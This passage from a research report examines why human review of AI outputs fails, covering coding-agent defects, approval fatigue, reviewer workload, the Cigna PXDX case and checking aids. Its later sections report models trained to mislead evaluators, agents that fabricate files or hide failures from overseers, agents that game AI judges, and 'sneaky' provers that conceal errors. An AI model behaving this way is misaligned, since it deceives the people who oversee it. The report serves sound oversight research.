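Recruiters without AI spent an average of 20.2 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds more, and those with the 85% AI spent 1.4 seconds less, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. The better AI led to less effort than the worse one. Recruiters also followed the better AI's advice more often, 74% of the time compared with 53% for the worse one.

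Working alone, recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time. The worse AI raised this by 3.1 percentage points and the better AI by 2.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .52). On a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the group with the worse AI did better, but only at the edge of statistical significance (p = .05 or .06). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for the time recruiters spent but not for their accuracy.

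Collins (2024) notes in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters using the AI with 85% accuracy were right only about 74% of the time, so the AI would have done better alone. In the theoretical model, Dell'Acqua assumes that people who make an effort always reach the right decision, which was far from true of these recruiters.

Collins also notes that, besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the worse one as performing "well" with "some" mistakes. Recruiters may have responded to the wording instead of the numbers. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current language model.

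### Where checks of an agent's code fail

The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is much more recent and shows how attempts to check fail. Each of the 36 participants did six tasks. The agent's code had a silent defect in two, was correct in two, and visibly failed the supplied tests in two. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions had fared, and then did the other three.

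The researchers traced what participants did in the 71 silent-defect cases with a usable result.

| Stage | All cases (71) | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required tests | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Repaired it | 26 | 9 | 17 |
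| Repaired it, including by other routes | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Few participants had given up on checking. The defect survived in 43 cases, and participants ran nothing beyond the required tests in only six of them. In 23, they made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In five, they investigated a plausible risk that was not the problem. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect without realising what it meant, and in four, they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

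One task shows why general checks failed. The agent had to add up customers' charges and refunds, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of the 12 people who faced this defect repaired it. Only one of 12 repaired a defect that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, so the chance of detecting a defect varied greatly between tasks.

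In 28 cases, then, people made extra checks and found no evidence of the defect. Someone who updates their beliefs as in the calculation above would count each of these as a success for the agent. The confidence ratings fit this account. In the first round, participants' confidence averaged 4.30 out of 5 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. In the second round, it averaged 4.22 and 3.94. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked differed more between the two outcomes, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones.

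Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience with agents did no better. This may be because everyday use rarely shows people which defects they have missed, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

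A visible failure seems to have made people more careful only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Trattner's equation would not predict that the effect fades so quickly. With a starting belief of 90% and a weight of 20, one failure lowers the believed reliability to 85.7%, and one success then raises it only to 86.4%. The failure may have caught people's attention without much changing their opinion of the agent. But the 11 cases came from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

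Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they chose better ones and more often understood the results. One participant was surprised to learn of a failure in the first round and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Everyone had also had more practice by the second round, and there was no group without feedback, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. Average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

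The tasks were short, one participant considered them low-stakes, and the agent's first attempt was wrong in two-thirds of them. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how people miss defects, but not about how they behave after hundreds of checks that found no defects.

### Trusting the AI or doubting the check

Some reviewers stop checking because they believe the AI is reliable, and others because they believe they could not find its errors. Dissanayake and colleagues heard both reasons. One interviewee checked the AI's work at first but stopped after deciding it was good. A participant in the experiment accepted code without fully understanding it and relied on the tests. Reviewers may doubt their ability to find errors more often when tasks are harder, since a smaller share of people in the survey by Hümmer and colleagues felt able to check answers to complex problems than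 to difficult ones.

The running example shows why the two beliefs call for different remedies. One reviewer thinks that 0.4% of changes contain a defect and that a check would find all of them. Another thinks that 10% contain a defect and that a check would find 4% of those. Both expect a check to find a defect 0.4% of the time, so both value it at 8 and decline to spend 10 on it. The table shows how each would value a check, ignoring false alarms, after learning that the true error rate is 5% or after getting a tool that they know catches half of all defects.

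| Reviewer's belief | Value of a check now | After learning the true error rate | After getting the better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is almost always right | 8 | 100 | 8 |
| Its errors are almost impossible to find | 8 | 4 | 100 |

When the reviewers learn the true error rate, the first starts checking again, but the second, who already thought errors were common, has even less reason to check. The tool helps only the second reviewer, because the first already expected to find every defect.

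A manager could find out which belief a reviewer holds by asking how many of the next 1,000 outputs will contain a serious error, and how many of those errors the reviewer would find. The first reviewer would answer four to both questions, while the second would answer 100 to the first and four to the second. Either could be wrong, since both beliefs are compatible with a long run of checks that find no errors.

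Suppose a manager shows the first reviewer a list of defects in changes the reviewer checked and approved. The reviewer learns that the AI is less reliable than it seemed and that their own checks don't work. Unless the manager also shows them how they could have found those defects, they may go from thinking that checking is unnecessary to thinking that it is futile.

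## How workload and lack of authority make review a formality

A reviewer may know that errors are common and how to find them, but not have time to look. In the running example, suppose one reviewer has 240 minutes a day for the agent's 100 code changes, or 2.4 minutes each. If an error takes an average of 20 minutes to find (k = 0.05), the best-effort formula gives 32 minutes per change. Spending that long on every change would take about 53 hours a day, which would require more than 13 such reviewers.

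### When the agent speeds up

At 2.4 minutes per change, the reviewer finds about 11% of defects. The table shows what happens when the agent produces more or fewer changes while the error rate stays at 5% and the reviewer still has 240 minutes. The last column assumes the reviewer needs two minutes to understand a change before looking for errors.

| Changes per day | Minutes for each | Defects per day | Found | Missed | Found if understanding takes two minutes |
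|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.53 | 1.97 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 5 | 0.57 | 4.43 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 10 | 0.58 | 9.42 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.6 | 20 | 0.59 | 19.41 | 0 |

When output doubles from 100 changes to 200, the reviewer finds almost the same number of defects and misses more than twice as many. The daily loss from missed defects rises from about 8,900 to 18,800. The agent's error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 2.4% to keep that loss from rising.

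A team that counts only the defects its reviewer finds would hardly notice the difference. *Flow-by-Flow* describes the general problem. If a fraction p of V outputs contain errors and review catches a fraction d of those, Vp(1 − d) errors go undetected, but the institution sees and responds to only the Vpd that were caught.

If a reviewer has 200 changes to check in a day and needs two minutes to understand each one, they run out of time before they can start looking for defects. Spending ten minutes on each of 24 changes instead would find about 0.4 defects a day, which is one argument for reviewing only a sample.

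These figures depend on the assumed detection curve, but evidence from patent offices suggests that less time leads to worse review. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents also request permission while they work, for example before running a command that deletes files. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that users then have to judge whether each step is accurate and safe, and what it might lead to, while trying to finish their own task. After many requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as "approval fatigue".

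The user can't judge a request properly without knowing the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the command would change. That information is long and scattered, and it often arrives faster than anyone can read it. Routine decisions also encourage quick, automatic judgements, and people do not easily switch to slower reasoning in the middle of a task. The user is therefore poorly prepared to notice a dangerous command that follows 50 harmless ones.

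Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Of these users, 62% had at some point either used a mode that skips permission checks or told the agent to stop asking before it ran shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks.

### What an approval rate can show

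An approval rate of 97% looks careless, but a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. Using the earlier symbols, with an "error" now meaning a dangerous command, the share of requests a user rejects is:

p·d + (1 − p)·f

Suppose that 1% of commands are dangerous. A user who catches all of them but wrongly rejects 2% of the safe ones will approve about 97% of all commands, and so will a user who catches none of them and wrongly rejects 3% of the safe ones. The approval rate alone therefore does not show whether a user is catching the dangerous commands.

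When someone knows the error rate from another source, they can use the rejection rate to calculate the largest share of errors a reviewer could be catching. For example, if 10% of commands were dangerous and a user rejected only 3% of requests, that user would miss at least 70% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. This suggests that people read some of what they are asked to approve, and that the low rejection rate for commands is not just due to general indifference. But a user may reject a plan because they want something different, without finding a mistake in it.

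To measure how often reviewers catch bad outputs, researchers need outputs they already know are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

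Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall comes from comparing different people, and those who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage their own projects. Real users may therefore do better, though most of them probably don't check every command.

Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing most approval requests in its product with an automated check. That check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers rejected only six of the 116 it let through, so adding their review would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the automated check stopped safe commands in this experiment, so the full drawbacks of either are unknown. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes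 to production infrastructure themselves.

### Review that continues in name

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster and at greater scale than people can oversee. Each added agent makes it worse by producing more activity to review. Saturation may begin long before a failure gets through, so a team could review shallowly for months without a known incident, especially if its defects cause no obvious errors.

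According to *Flow-by-Flow*, reviewers can check every output properly only if V × L is no greater than C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time a proper review of each takes, and C is the reviewer time available. Beyond that limit, some outputs go unread or all of them get less scrutiny. The coverage ratio, C/(V × L), is the share of the necessary review time that is available. In the running example it is 240/3,200, or 7.5%, and it halves when the agent's output doubles.

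Reviewers can keep approving outputs at the same pace after they stop checking, because the organisation still needs a verdict on each one. Deciding without reading avoids a growing backlog, which would be easy to see and would draw complaints from the people waiting for decisions.

Hiring may only delay the problem. If load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years. *Flow-by-Flow* is mainly about institutions such as patent offices and courts, which let anyone submit work and do not control the volume. A software team can slow its own agent down, but it then loses some of the output it adopted the agent to produce.

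*Flow-by-Flow* argues that better models won't necessarily reduce the need for review, because the total number of failures still increases if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. The argument is theoretical, and nobody has calibrated its hypothesized capacity condition against real institutions. It also leaves open how quickly reviewers' own tools will improve.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

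In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PXDX, an internal system at Cigna, a large American health insurer. PXDX checks each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts that test or procedure. If the patient's diagnosis is not on the list, the system flags the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

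The reviews took about 100 hours in total, when five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000. Former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former company doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a month, including one for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The patient, himself a physician, appealed twice, and seven months after the test an outside reviewer found it justified.

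Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

The doctors seem to have worked fast because the process was designed that way, not because they were tired. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. At a few hundred dollars each, a proper review would have cost more than the denial saved.

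One Cigna document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so the company was also unlikely to hear about many of its mistakes. An insurer that denies a valid claim keeps the money unless the patient appeals, so it has less reason than the patient to want a careful check.

PXDX matched codes against a list and was not a language model. The case is still relevant because many states require a doctor to make such decisions, and a doctor's signature on an automated result appears to meet that requirement.

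Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty to proceed (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). The judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them (Bloomberg Law, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025).

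The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) removed one plaintiff from the case in August 2026, leaving two named plaintiffs. Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed exchanging arguments between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. A separate class action over PXDX is under way in Connecticut.

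### Responsible but unable to change the result

The doctors' names appeared on Cigna's denial letters, but according to former employees, the list had already determined the outcome. This is the split between authority and responsibility that Woods described in 1985. A reviewer can agree with the machine in one click but needs time, and usually a justification, to disagree. *Flow-by-Flow* uses Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system without meaningful control over it.

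Because the value of a check depends on the reviewer's authority, a reviewer whose reports are mostly ignored has good reason to stop checking, even with plenty of time. In the running example, with k at 0.05, no check is worth starting if the team acts on fewer than one report in five. Hiring more reviewers would then increase approvals without increasing checking.

A reviewer may also have the authority to correct one output but not to fix whatever keeps producing the errors. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who reviewed cases that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. Day said the files increasingly contained mistakes, such as the wrong name, body part or disease. She corrected one file in which a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation.

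Those corrections changed the result for individual patients. But Day said managers did not want to hear about the mistakes, told her to work faster and put her on a performance improvement plan. Cigna called Day a "disgruntled" former employee and said its policies do not encourage denials, according to Newser. Nurses, not an AI, had prepared these files, so the case is evidence of how an organisation can treat a reviewer's findings, not of how people respond to AI.

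Failing to fix the source of an error can cost much more than failing to fix one output. Suppose the same misunderstanding causes one of the agent's five defects each day. Correcting a single change saves the team 2,000, while correcting the agent's instructions saves 2,000 a day for as long as the misunderstanding would have continued. A reviewer who can correct only individual changes will keep seeing the same defect and may reasonably conclude that reporting it is pointless.

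*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that reviewers have the power to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools or roll back its actions. Without such power, they can approve what an agent does but cannot meaningfully intervene.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its outputs and remain alert to automation bias. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to interrupt the system. Under Article 26, organisations using such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

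The Act therefore addresses authority, but it contains much less about time. Neither article sets a minimum time per output, a maximum workload or a share of errors that overseers must catch. A regulator might argue that "necessary support" includes enough hours for the job, but an employer could dispute how many hours are enough. *Flow-by-Flow* objects that oversight mandates specify what reviewers must do but not how their capacity should keep up with the volume.

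Attention is even harder to require by law. Article 14 calls for awareness of automation bias, but in the research that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, training and instructions did not prevent the bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* criticizes governance frameworks more broadly for barely addressing whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements at every decision.

Under the Act, these duties were originally to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

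### When unread approvals become training data

Weak review can also affect later models. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a possible feedback loop in which developers treat users' approvals as evidence that an agent did well. Tired users approve fluent explanations quickly, so training favours outputs that are easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which then make careful review less likely. The paper argues this could happen without any developer intending it, but does not test whether it has.

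Approvals can skew training when they depend on the wrong thing, as when raters go by polish. An agent that lists its doubts about each change, for example, slows the reviewer down. It could get fewer approvals than an agent that makes more mistakes but writes short, confident summaries, and training would then favour the worse agent. A reviewer who approved every change unread would do little harm of this kind, because the labels would not favour one change over another.

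Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed something close to this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on human preferences, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether the models' answers were correct. The training made the models better at convincing people but not at the tasks. People accepted incorrect answers more often than before the training, by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 on programming problems. Some of the trained model's programs were wrong but passed the tests that evaluators were likely to write, and its code became harder to read.

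The models in that experiment are far weaker than current ones, and developers now rely less on human ratings. But more recent research still finds that people can approve of responses that aren't good for them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites work in which users preferred models that validated them more often. It also cites a study of real conversations with Claude in which users favourably rated exchanges that had left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality.

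The same paper discusses "agentic upward deception", in which agents conceal that they have failed, for instance by fabricating files or presenting unsupported results. An agent that could predict what its overseer was unlikely to inspect could hide a failure there. These findings show that agents can produce misleading reports, but not that they learned to do so because reviewers approved work without reading it.

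Replacing the human rater with an AI does not remove the problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that an AI judge may share the errors of the system it evaluates, and that an agent trained on a judge's scores may learn to exploit that judge's weaknesses. Automated tests are less affected by a confident summary, but silent defects pass them too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* accepts that developers can still train on human approvals if they check them against an independent measure of how well people were reviewing.

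## Ways to make AI outputs easier to check

A reviewer with too little time can catch more errors if the errors become quicker to find. The reviewer in the running example has 2.4 minutes for each code change and finds 11% of defects when a defect takes an average of 20 minutes to find. That share would rise to 38% if the average fell to five minutes, and to 91% if it fell to one minute.

Checking aids can help reviewers find errors faster, or find errors they could never have found by reading the output, for example by giving them access to a source. Aids can also make reviewers less likely to catch errors by leading them to stop early. Review times alone are not enough to tell which has happened, because a reviewer who had sensibly given up may spend longer on each output once errors can be found.

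### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Many AI systems explain their answers, but experiments have often found that people given explanations accept wrong answers as readily as people without them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that checking the explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this by asking participants which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit, and some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so these participants could find the mistake by following the line.

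On small and medium mazes, the drawn route did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it made them accept wrong exits less often. A small maze is easy to solve without help, so the route saves little work, but following a line through a large maze is much easier than solving it. Written directions ("left, up, right") are tedious to trace, and people who received them accepted wrong exits about as often as people who received no explanation. In an exploratory test, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

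People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain, so an explanation reduces misplaced reliance only if it reduces that effort enough.

Every wrong explanation in these experiments contained a visible mistake, but a language model can also defend a wrong answer with an argument that is internally consistent and starts from a false premise. A reviewer may spend time reading such an argument and still not find the error.

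Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people judge its answers. Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to competition-style mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. The study was small, but it found no sign that the reasoning helped.

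For larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used AI models as raters, whose verdicts agreed moderately well with the students'. The most accurate models tended to write justifications that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because their errors were harder to spot. Training on human preferences also made errors harder to spot in one small model. When wrong answers to school arithmetic problems had fooled a rater who didn't see the model's reasoning, raters who did see it recognised 72% of them as wrong before the training and 60% afterwards.

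Comparing a mathematical solution with the model's other attempts reliably helped raters, as did adding the results of an outside fact-check to a factual answer. Both gave raters information that was missing from the original justification. Rewording the justifications or adding well-calibrated statements of confidence did not reliably help.

### Putting the source beside the answer

Reviewers can get such information directly from the source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third had a language model's explanation.

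The table gives their average results. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong.

| Material provided | Seconds per judgement | Judgements that were right | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
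| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people given the explanation were the fastest and missed the most errors. The researchers told them that a different AI would check each answer, but had actually prompted that AI to justify the answer, although its output sometimes included objections anyway. An explanation that gave the case for and against each answer might have done less harm.

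The passages saved time without making people miss more errors, but they led to more false alarms. If the same rates held in the running example, checking with the full article would be worth about 56 per output, compared with 50 for the passages and 37 for the explanation. The differences in reading time are too small to change that order. Passages can also leave out something the reviewer needs. When an answer summarised or combined information from across the article, people with the full text were the most accurate, but their lead over people with passages was not statistically significant.

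Highlighting, like explanations, can make people more likely to accept wrong answers. In *HoT* (2025), a model marked the facts in each question that supported its reasoning. With the highlights, people judged its answers nearly 25% faster. Their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 84.5% when the answer was correct, but fell to 54.8% when it was wrong. The highlights seem to have made answers look better supported even when they were wrong.

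The order in which people see the evidence may matter too. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied a chatbot that looks up relationships between foods, chemicals and diseases in a database drawn from more than 155,000 scientific papers. In a first study, five graduate students used an ordinary chat window beside tables of evidence. They tended to read the answer first and then search the tables for support. One stopped after checking "a couple of strings of information".

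The researchers then built VArify, which shows a summary of the evidence before the answer. Reviewers tick a box to reveal the answer. They can inspect the evidence in stages, starting with broad groups of foods and chemicals, then single relationships, and finally the sentence in the original paper. This is meant to save effort by letting reviewers open the details only where something looks doubtful. They can also correct the search and run it again.

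Six food scientists tried the system. One wondered why so few foods appeared for heart disease and found that the chatbot had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. The same scientist doubted that blueberries contain curcumin and traced the claim to a paper in which researchers had injected the blueberries with it.

Errors of this kind are hard to notice in a fluent answer, but the study had no comparison group and did not measure time or detection rates. Two participants sometimes overlooked the box that revealed the answer, and one found the delay confusing. An AI also writes the opening summary, so the summary could mislead reviewers before they reach the evidence. Both discoveries depended on the reviewer already knowing enough to be suspicious. If the database search misses a relevant fact and the reviewer doesn't recall it, nothing on the screen shows that it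 is missing.

Checking aids may also affect how well people check without them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes testing people on new claims some time after the aid is removed. As a reason for concern, Trattner cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain the fall.

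### Tests that run on every output

Someone writes an automated test once, before the review, and it then runs on every later output with almost no further effort. For example, the charge-and-refund test would have exposed a defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. If such a test took an hour to write and caught one of the five defects in the running example each day, it would cost 60 once and save 2,000 a day.

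A test catches almost every error it covers and no others, so running more tests of the same kind won't find silent defects. An agent that writes both the code and its tests can also build the same misunderstanding into both. The reviewer then has to ask which cases the tests leave out, which is usually quicker than reading all the code.

Good tests can make reading the code less worthwhile. If new tests caught 80% of the defects, the error rate would fall from 5% to 1%. Where a defect takes 20 minutes to find by hand, the search would then no longer be worth starting. The reviewer would be right to stop, and the team would lose 2,000 a day to missed defects, compared with 10,000 with neither the new tests nor a reviewer.

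### Training models to write answers people can follow

Developers can also train a model to make its answers easier to check. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games for this purpose in 2021. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) built on their work. It reported that a model trained only to get school mathematics problems right wrote solutions that people with limited time struggled to judge.

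One way to make AI outputs easier to check is to train models through a game. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it plays a "helpful" role and with wrong ones when it plays a "sneaky" role. Each round of training makes the verifier harder to fool, so the helpful prover has to write solutions whose correctness is easier to see.

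Solutions that were clearer to the small verifier were also clearer to people. This unexpected result matters because developers can't ask people to judge every training example. However, sneaky solutions that were harder for small models to detect were also harder for people to detect, so the method also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes.

The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by leaving the model that solves the problem unchanged and training a second model to rewrite the solution in a checkable form. It leaves tests with human judges to future work, so the evidence that people benefit still comes mainly from school mathematics, where most reviewers could have solved the problem themselves.

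### Letting two models argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than they have. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person decides between them. The person may not have to find the flaw in a wrong answer, because the opposing model can win by pointing it out.

Early tests of debate between AI models had mixed results. Short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts, but debates worked better when only the models could see the text. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while advice from a single model lowered it by 1.3%.

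*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

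Debate improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but people who guessed after the debate would have been right half the time. Just over half of the improvement could therefore have come from people abandoning a misleading belief and guessing, without learning which statement was true. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting groups discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

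Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

A full debate would also take two or three minutes to read, since each turn could run to 100 words. The reviewer in the running example has only that long for a code change. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, one of the two statements was always false. In code review, a debater would have to argue that a change contained a defect even though 95 out of 100 changes contain none. A skilled debater might then cause many false alarms, which these experiments did not test for.

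### How 416 people used an AI's help

Another approach is to break a task into smaller questions. A reviewer who can't judge a 40-page report as a whole may be able to judge whether one figure matches its source. But this approach can miss errors in how the parts fit together, or in something that none of the smaller questions covers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Xu and colleagues in which splitting up tasks helped with facts and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The smaller questions were about the content of a conversation, and none covered whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

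Shi and colleagues then tested a revised version of this method and another form of help in the largest study of its kind. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Three people judged each item under each of three conditions. Some items asked whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task, while others tested factual knowledge, reasoning or cultural understanding. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and models made many mistakes.

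In the first condition, people worked alone and did not see a model's answer. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash divided the task into subtasks, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The study took the most common answer among the three people as their joint answer.

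| Form of help | Overall accuracy, alone and assisted | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% and 61.7% | Fell from 36.7% to 20.6% | Rose by 7.3 points |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 62.5% and 64.5% | Fell from 36.2% to 21.8% | Rose by 11.5 points |

Illingworth's figures near the start come from the first row. They describe joint verdicts, and "catching" an error means answering correctly where the model, working alone, did not.

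Overall accuracy barely changed because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items. Accuracy on those items fell by 16.1 points, which lowered overall accuracy by 5.6 points, while improvement on the rest raised it by 4.8. But a team that already has the model's answer benefits from a person's judgment only where the model is wrong, and on those items the assisted groups did much worse.

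Accuracy also fell on safety judgements. On detailed plans that a household robot should have refused, it was 89.7% for people working alone, 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

People seldom used the help as intended. On the deception task, when Sonnet's favoured answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, only 11% of those who picked a suggestion picked the right one. They didn't know which answer Sonnet favoured, so the reasons it gave may have swayed them. The subtasks often left people little to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions.

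In one case, an AI answered as if the user were male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people working alone recognised the deception. Two of the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions judged the message honest, which was the answer Sonnet favoured.

Spending longer did not necessarily help. In another case, people chose the better of two replies to a user. Those working alone took 27 to 80 seconds and chose the reply the original user had preferred. Those given subtasks took 57 to 347 seconds and all chose the other. Gemini had already filled in several answers that favoured that reply, so people working through the subtasks were following Gemini's reasoning.

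Subtasks could even lead people to wrong answers when the model's answer was right. Gemini correctly answered a question about a Danish film director, but the people it assisted saw only subtasks. Each person started from a different suggested fact, and they ended with three different wrong names.

These comparisons are observational. The researchers collected the conditions in separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not show random assignment, so different kinds of people may have ended up in each condition. Each form of help also came from only one model, so the study cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model. On two sets of factual questions, the assisting models had no web search, while the versions used for comparison did. This may partly explain why accuracy on one of those sets fell by 26.3 points with suggested answers.

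The fall on items the model got wrong appeared with both forms of help. People given AI explanations showed a similar fall in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, which did assign people at random. Shi and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. Another option is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's.

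### When two checkers make the same mistakes

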